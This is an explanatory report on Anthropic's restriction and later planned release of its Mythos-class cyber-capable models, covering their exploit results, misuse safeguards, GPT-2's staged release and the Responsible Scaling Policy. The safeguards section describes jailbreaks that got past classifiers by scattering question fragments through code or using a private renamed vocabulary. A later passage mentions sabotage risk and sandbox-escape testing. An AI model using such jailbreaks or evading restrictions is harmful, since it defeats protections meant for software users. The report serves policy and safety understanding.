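# Anthropic's reversal from restricting Mythos to planning its general release in May 2026

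## Background: AI models that find software flaws, and how developers limit access

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. On 28 May it said in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that it expected to bring models of that class to all its customers "in the coming weeks". It released one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a set of new safeguards against misuse.

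### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All software has bugs, and most of them do little harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that gives an outsider a way to crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. A patch is corrected code that the developers release to remove the flaw. A vulnerability that the developers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

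For example, Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for tight security, and organisations run firewalls on it. The vulnerability let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. A program that used the flaw to do this would be an exploit. The flaw was a zero-day until Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers, who have since patched it.

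A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit machines that haven't been updated. Attackers did this long before AI, but AI makes it faster. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually tell the developers first and the public later. For many flaws still unpatched in April, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a text. These will let the company prove later what it knew without revealing the text now.

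Defenders and attackers need almost the same skill, which is why it is called dual use. Both search code for mistakes, and defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real or to test whether a company's own network would survive an attack. The difference is who is asking and whose machine is the target, and a model given only a request and some code often cannot check either. For a long time, few people had the expertise to find serious flaws, which provided some protection. Anthropic argued in April that AI had sharply cut the cost and expertise required, and that defenders should therefore get the new model first. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

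### What a model can do and what a user can get from it

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* lists the company's model tiers in rising order of capability as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Prices give a rough sense of the gap. Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $25 per million of output. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much. Capability within a tier changes over time, so a newer model can outscore an older one from a higher tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for November 2026 in which a newer Opus model, tested without its safeguards, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for the slightly older Mythos 5.1.

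The top tier contains Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which both launched on 9 June and are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with safeguards on, and Mythos to vetted users with some of them off. It can do this because customers never receive a copy of the model. They send requests over a network to computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can add any checks it chooses between the request and the answer.

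Developers can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and undo its restrictions. Every safeguard on Fable 5 therefore depends on Anthropic preventing the theft of its weights.

The oldest safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which it mostly does. But users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for particular questions, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic defines it as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets a user deal with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Developers fear this kind most because once one person finds it, thousands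 can copy it.

Because training alone is not reliable, developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds them. An earlier version used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer, and attackers found ways past both. Some scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to answer in a private vocabulary, with chemicals renamed as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. In tests with paid attackers, the older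 pair let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts and the new design let through 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

Examining every exchange closely takes a lot of computation, so the researchers then added a simpler first check that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity and adds almost no computation. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on that version, and none found a way to get detailed answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions.

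That is a good result, but it has limits. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers write that no defence is perfectly robust. Jailbreaks may also make the model less capable, which gives some protection. When Cunningham and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 answer a hard science exam under two fragmenting jailbreaks, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests, however, that a patient attacker could find a jailbreak that weakens the model less.

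A classifier can also block harmless requests, which are called false positives. A developer can always catch more attackers by accepting more false positives. The earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the new one flagged 0.05%. These figures may not apply to Mythos, because the forbidden questions in these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a fairly narrow field that few customers ask about. Honest engineers ask for help finding software flaws every day, so a classifier that blocks those requests will annoy many more people.

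Monitoring and vetting address some of the misuse that classifiers miss. A developer that keeps records of traffic for a time can spot an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests, close the accounts behind it and fix the gap. This approach accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed, and Anthropic says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Vetting deals with the dual-use problem more directly, because the developer checks who the user is and what the work is for before giving access to restricted abilities. Developers call this trusted access, and Axios notes that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, has a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models. However, vetting is slow and leaves most people out.

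### Capability thresholds

Developers usually decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need restricted access by considering its uplift, the harmful ability it gives someone beyond what other available tools already give. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift. If a developer compares its model with rivals' current models, the measured uplift shrinks each time a rival catches up, even though the model has not changed. The rule on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's policy avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

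A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger protections. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes this as an if-then rule: if a model has a given capability, the developer must delay release, or even further development, until specified protections are in place. In the paper's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The protections must make determined users reliably fail to get that advice from the model and make terrorists very unlikely to obtain its weights. The rule is attractive partly for political reasons, because people who expect such models next year and people who never expect them can both agree to a rule that requires little of developers until a model nears the threshold.

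It is hard to establish whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. An ideal test would give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give a second group only the laboratory, and see who produces a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers run easier ones, such as exam questions in biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it, so developers often act early to leave a margin of safety.

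Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient also takes judgement. Developers commonly hire red teams, people who try to break the safeguards, and treat the safeguards as sufficient if the red team fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers' frameworks commonly call for an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

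Such rules are now common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, covers the published policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a release. All twelve promise some protections on released models. The dangers they name most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

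A threshold of this kind only delays a release. A developer that withholds a model in April and offers a similar one in June, with stronger protections, may be following an if-then rule, or it may have lowered its standard for "sufficient" protections under commercial pressure. Outsiders can't tell which unless the developer publishes what it tested and the results.

### The precedent of GPT-2

Staged release means releasing a model in steps, with checks in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the intervals as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Its leading example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write passable paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version and withhold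 the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the model for misleading news stories, impersonation, spam and phishing, though it had no cases of such use to cite. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

Many people thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the model, or at least handled the decision badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld it, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

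OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile outside partners studied the versions that the public did not have. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) gives the main findings:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do readers believe the text? | Readers in a Cornell University survey rated its credibility at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model |
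| Can extremists adapt it? | Yes: researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained it to produce propaganda for four ideologies |
| Can software detect its output? | In about 95% of cases, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone |
| Did anyone misuse it? | OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to publish the last version. Withholding it was also achieving less and less, which presumably added to that willingness. By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019). By November, larger models were in circulation.

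The lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay helped, or that misuse went unnoticed, so it does not show that the caution was pointless. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach there as practice, saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei were among the seven people who signed the February announcement, and all three later co-founded Anthropic.

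Anthropic had firmer grounds for restricting Mythos in April 2026 than OpenAI had for its caution in 2019. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had acted out of general precaution, not knowing what it had, whereas Mythos could give attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He said he was taking Anthropic's word for this because large technology and security firms were cooperating and a false claim would quickly have come to light.

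OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and each step was final because nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic has staged access according to who the users are and which safeguards are in place. It has kept the weights, so it can tighten a classifier or withdraw the model after release. OpenAI eventually published the model it had held back, whereas Anthropic made the wider release of Mythos-class models depend on protections it had not yet built.

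Delaying a release also helps more when the risk comes from software flaws. A patch, once installed, closes a hole permanently, whereas nine months of waiting did little to make readers harder to fool. But the time available was limited, because Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities and that some of them might take less care.

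## April 2026: what Mythos Preview could do and why it was withheld

### The leak and the announcement

Anthropic revealed Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune on 26 March, reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished website files publicly searchable. The company's blog software made uploads public by default. One of the files was a draft post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. After Fortune contacted it, Anthropic closed off the files, blamed human error and confirmed that a small group of customers was testing the model.

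The draft contained much of the plan that Anthropic announced twelve days later. The company described the model in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Organisations would get early access to strengthen their code first. Anthropic also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Cost may therefore have been another reason to limit access, though Anthropic didn't give it as one in April.

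Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company spent 24 hours before giving staff access checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Later tests showed a large jump in hacking ability, and the company decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, which it announced on 7 April. It still published the system card, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

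### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model. The largest difference was in building exploits. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic then made the task into a standard test. It gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and allowed five attempts from each group, or 250 in all. An attempt counted as a full success only if the model ran code it had chosen and used it to copy a secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits in 181 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

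These successes would not have broken into a real user's computer. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which walls off web pages from the rest of the machine, and other defences. Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Altogether it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use just one, unreliably.

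In a second test, which covered more software, Carlini and colleagues ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is few compared with the roughly 7,000 starting points in the test, but a single success may be enough for an attacker.

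The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 tasks. Each task describes a known flaw in real software, and the model has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI also thinks that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, so Mythos Preview was close to the highest possible score and the test can't show how far ahead it is.

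Partly for that reason, Anthropic put more weight on previously unknown flaws in real software, which a model can't have memorised. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Willison checked part of this account by finding OpenBSD's notice of the fix, dated 25 March, and confirming that the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

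The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, and they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more serious. It was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running the system's file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first instruction. The model did less well against Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It found flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits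 that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control over it.

Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This may be the most important claim for a decision about general release, because it concerns people who could not have done the work themselves. But it is an anecdote, and the post doesn't report how many engineers tried or how many failed.

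### The UK institute's tests

The best independent evidence in April came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

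Real attacks involve many such steps in a row, on many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, from first exploration to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker using more tokens might have got further.

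AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but that nobody could yet tell how it would perform against well-defended ones. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* similarly concluded from AISI's results that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

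Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second network, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part and never really got to the industrial part. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic included in the system card, challenged the model to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and it found no new way out.

AISI's April evaluation, however, tested an early version. AISI later received a newer one and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies it as the version Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April, so the April evaluation understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was withholding. The simulated networks were still undefended.

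### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named twelve launch partners, counting itself:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing
- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software
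- Anthropic

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to check their own code and open-source code.

The terms allowed only defensive security work, such as searching for flaws or testing whether an organisation's own systems could withstand an attack. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay the normal price. It also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups and $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, so they are not directly comparable to the cash. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic said it would report publicly within 90 days.

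Anthropic had also briefed American officials before the launch, including the national cybersecurity agency and the centre that tests AI models for the government, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also warned that a private company now held working attacks on much of the world's software and that its model had become a much more attractive target for theft, two problems that restricting access does not address.

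### The reasons for withholding the model

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic therefore could not easily have sold a version that was excellent at programming but poor at hacking. Rivals would probably develop the same ability soon, since every leading developer was pursuing the same improvements. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that models with public weights were perhaps six months from catching up at finding bugs. After that, he said, criminals could find and use flaws cheaply and without leaving traces for the police.

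Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its findings. Fixing them was slow because people had to do much of the work. Anthropic paid security contractors to confirm each report before sending it, to avoid flooding maintainers with false alarms. Some maintainers were already struggling. Willison noted that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, had said he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them good ones written with AI. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to find many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

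Patched flaws were also a danger, because Mythos Preview could write exploits for them. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the promising ones to exploit. It picked 40, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit for them succeeded. The published examples needed a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines, but Carlini and colleagues say that the company was reporting equally complex ones that did not need it.

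Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare the model's arrival to that of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws, and they did, but defenders now depend on them. A company that can check its code before shipping it has an advantage over an attacker who sees it only afterwards. But a careless release could favour attackers in the period before defenders catch up. Anthropic gave defenders the model first to shorten that period.

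This argument supports only a delay, and Anthropic didn't say it would withhold such models forever. The company said it lacked good enough safeguards. Its classifiers sorted risky activity into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; exploit development, which is sometimes legitimate but can do great harm; and searching for vulnerabilities, which is usually legitimate. Anthropic monitored these activities among the Glasswing partners but blocked none of them, because the partners needed to do this work. For a general release, it planned to block the first group entirely and the second in many or most cases.

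Monitoring alone would have been weak protection for a public release. Nolan recalls that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool, which then ran on a much less capable model, in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations before the company noticed.

Other dangers played a smaller part. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of the model helping someone create new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. It said it was withholding the model "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on severe risks, did not require the decision. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) said that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability both to turn flaws into tools for an attack and to combine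 those tools into a complete attack.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic wrote in the announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", which people later held against the company. But in the same sentence, Anthropic said its "eventual goal" was "to enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", both for security work and for the models' other uses. It first had to develop safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to launch these with "an upcoming Claude Opus model", so that it could improve them on a model less risky than Mythos Preview.

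Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview and, in the same sentence, made the release of similar models a goal. Many readers took away only the first part. Platformer, for example, fairly summarized that part when it reported that Anthropic considered the model "too dangerous to release to the general public". The eventual sale of a Mythos-class model should not have surprised anyone who read the whole passage, but how soon it happened might well have, because Anthropic gave no date. Anthropic also didn't say how well the safeguards would have to work or who would judge them, which left the company free to decide later that they were good enough.

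### Was the danger exaggerated?

Willison sided with Anthropic but pointed out that a company gets a lot of attention by calling its product too dangerous to release. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical, saying in a recorded interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that many smaller models were just as capable.

Outsiders also found it hard to check Anthropic's claims, because the company could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the system card for spending only seven of its 244 pages on the supposed danger, and for including no comparison baseline or standard severity ratings in those pages. The complaint about baselines is only half right, because the pages do compare Mythos Preview with older Claude models. But they don't show what ordinary fuzzers would have found on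 the same software, which is the comparison a sceptic would want.

Anthropic offered one check on its claim that the model had found thousands of flaws. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing problems, but weaker evidence for the total, because Anthropic hired the reviewers and sent them the most severe findings first.

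Critics also challenged the Firefox result. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport relayed the objection that the test was run with common security features switched off and relied on bugs that Opus had already found. Both points are true, and Anthropic had disclosed them. But they do little to explain the difference between the models, since Opus 4.6 almost always failed under the same conditions.

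The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, and another labeled the code secure. Fort concluded that a good system built around a model matters more than the model itself, a conclusion in which AISLE has a commercial interest.

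The experiment left out the hardest part of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the small models got detailed context, including which code to look at. Mythos Preview had to find the few relevant lines among hundreds of files. Fort acknowledged that he had not shown small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

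After publication, a reader pointed out that a model that calls everything vulnerable would also have passed the FreeBSD test. Fort then gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Anyone who used those three to scan a large program would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

Even so, Fort was right that earlier models could already find many flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer whom Willison quotes, said that AI-written bug reports had suddenly gone from worthless to real about a month before he spoke. Anthropic agreed, and told defenders without access to Mythos to start with Opus 4.6, which had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Stenberg saw no evidence that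 it found problems better than earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard case, because its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools.

Results from other users looked much more dramatic. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). It is hard to know how much of this was due to Mythos, because Palo Alto Networks also used OpenAI's models and organisations with free credits were searching far harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same bugs if anyone had spent as much on running them.

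The evidence on exploits is clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It also found that some early comparisons showing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be just as good had used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics mostly did not dispute Mythos's advantage here. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Fort's experiment and another replication both allowed that Mythos might be better at building usable exploits.

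The evidence therefore mostly supports the sceptics on finding flaws and Anthropic on exploiting them. On balance, this strengthens the case for withholding the model, because defenders can do much of their work without a finished exploit, as Fort himself argued, while attackers can do very little without one. Anthropic mainly withheld the ability attackers lacked. But it could not keep the flaws secret, because anyone willing to spend enough on cheaper models could already look for them.

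## What written safety frameworks required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when its models need stronger protections, but the policy was not the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and for most of its history the policy was an if-then rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. People who remembered that commitment had reason to expect it to cover a model that could attack the world's main operating systems. But Anthropic had rewritten the policy by April 2026, and neither the old version nor the new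 one set a threshold for hacking.

### Version 3 of the policy

The rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview the same day, so the company was revising its rules while it trained the model. Version 3.1, which made small clarifications, took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement.

Older versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on AI Safety Levels, fixed packages of protections. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching package in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the thresholds but attaches two lists to each, one of protections Anthropic plans to have whatever its competitors do, and one of often stricter protections it thinks every leading developer should have. Anthropic aims to promote the stricter protections but "cannot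 commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company paused development to build protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

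Version 3.1 has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep its existing protections, which include classifiers, vetting of exempted users and defences against theft of the weights |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help an expert-backed team to make a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about specific threats |
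| Sabotage | Use its access inside an important organisation to make a later catastrophe much more likely, on purpose or by accident | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and get outside review of its reports |

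The policy does not address cyberattacks by customers. It covers hacking only indirectly, since a model might plant vulnerabilities as part of sabotage and outsiders might hack in and steal the weights. Anthropic wrote that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves other dangers to documents such as its Usage Policy, the rules that customers must follow.

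Neither version 2.2 nor version 3 had a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability that Anthropic would keep studying, and it mentioned tiered access as something to consider for models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic did roughly that when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, although the passage was gone by then.

### Risk reports and who approves them

The main new duty in version 3 is that Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe each threat, the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, and the protections in place. Anthropic must also estimate the remaining risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose any noteworthy departures from the protections it described last time. When the company announced the rewrite, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and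 accountable.

If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. It usually does this in the system card, and does not write a full risk report for every model.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose the risk. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report omits information an outside expert would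 need. On 29 April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases.

The policy promises a delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither situation applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold and expected rivals to catch up soon.

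The company may still hold a model back outside those situations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its list of changes that version 3.0 already allowed this and version 3.1 only made it clearer. The clarification came shortly before the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

### How Anthropic applied the policy to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the baseline. It mostly discussed Opus 4.6 and found the risk low or very low in all four areas. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable, so Anthropic reassessed all four areas.

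Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It applied its protections as though the model had, and judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel weapons. In a trial, biologists with doctorates tried to design catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. But Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams significant help by making them more productive. It said it had meant more than that, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably change the wording.

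The judgement about automated research required the most interpretation. Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into an index and compared recent progress with earlier progress. Depending on where it divided the period, its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Most of that range is above a doubling, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human discoveries explained the gains it could identify. It could not publish the details without revealing research secrets. In a survey, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that even this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It concluded that the model was below the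 threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic assessed sabotage separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the only risk document it devoted to Mythos Preview alone. The update rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and noted that the model's skill at cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions. But the update covered only harm that a model causes on its own initiative. It expressly excluded deliberate misuse by people, which was the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

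The policy would have permitted a general release in April. Anthropic had found the risk low or very low in each of the four areas, and for novel weapons it said this would hold even if it released the model to everyone. It would have had to expand its written assessment, which did not consider what the model might do inside other AI companies or governments. But the policy did not require it to consider how criminals might use the model to attack other people's software.

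### How Anthropic applied it to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

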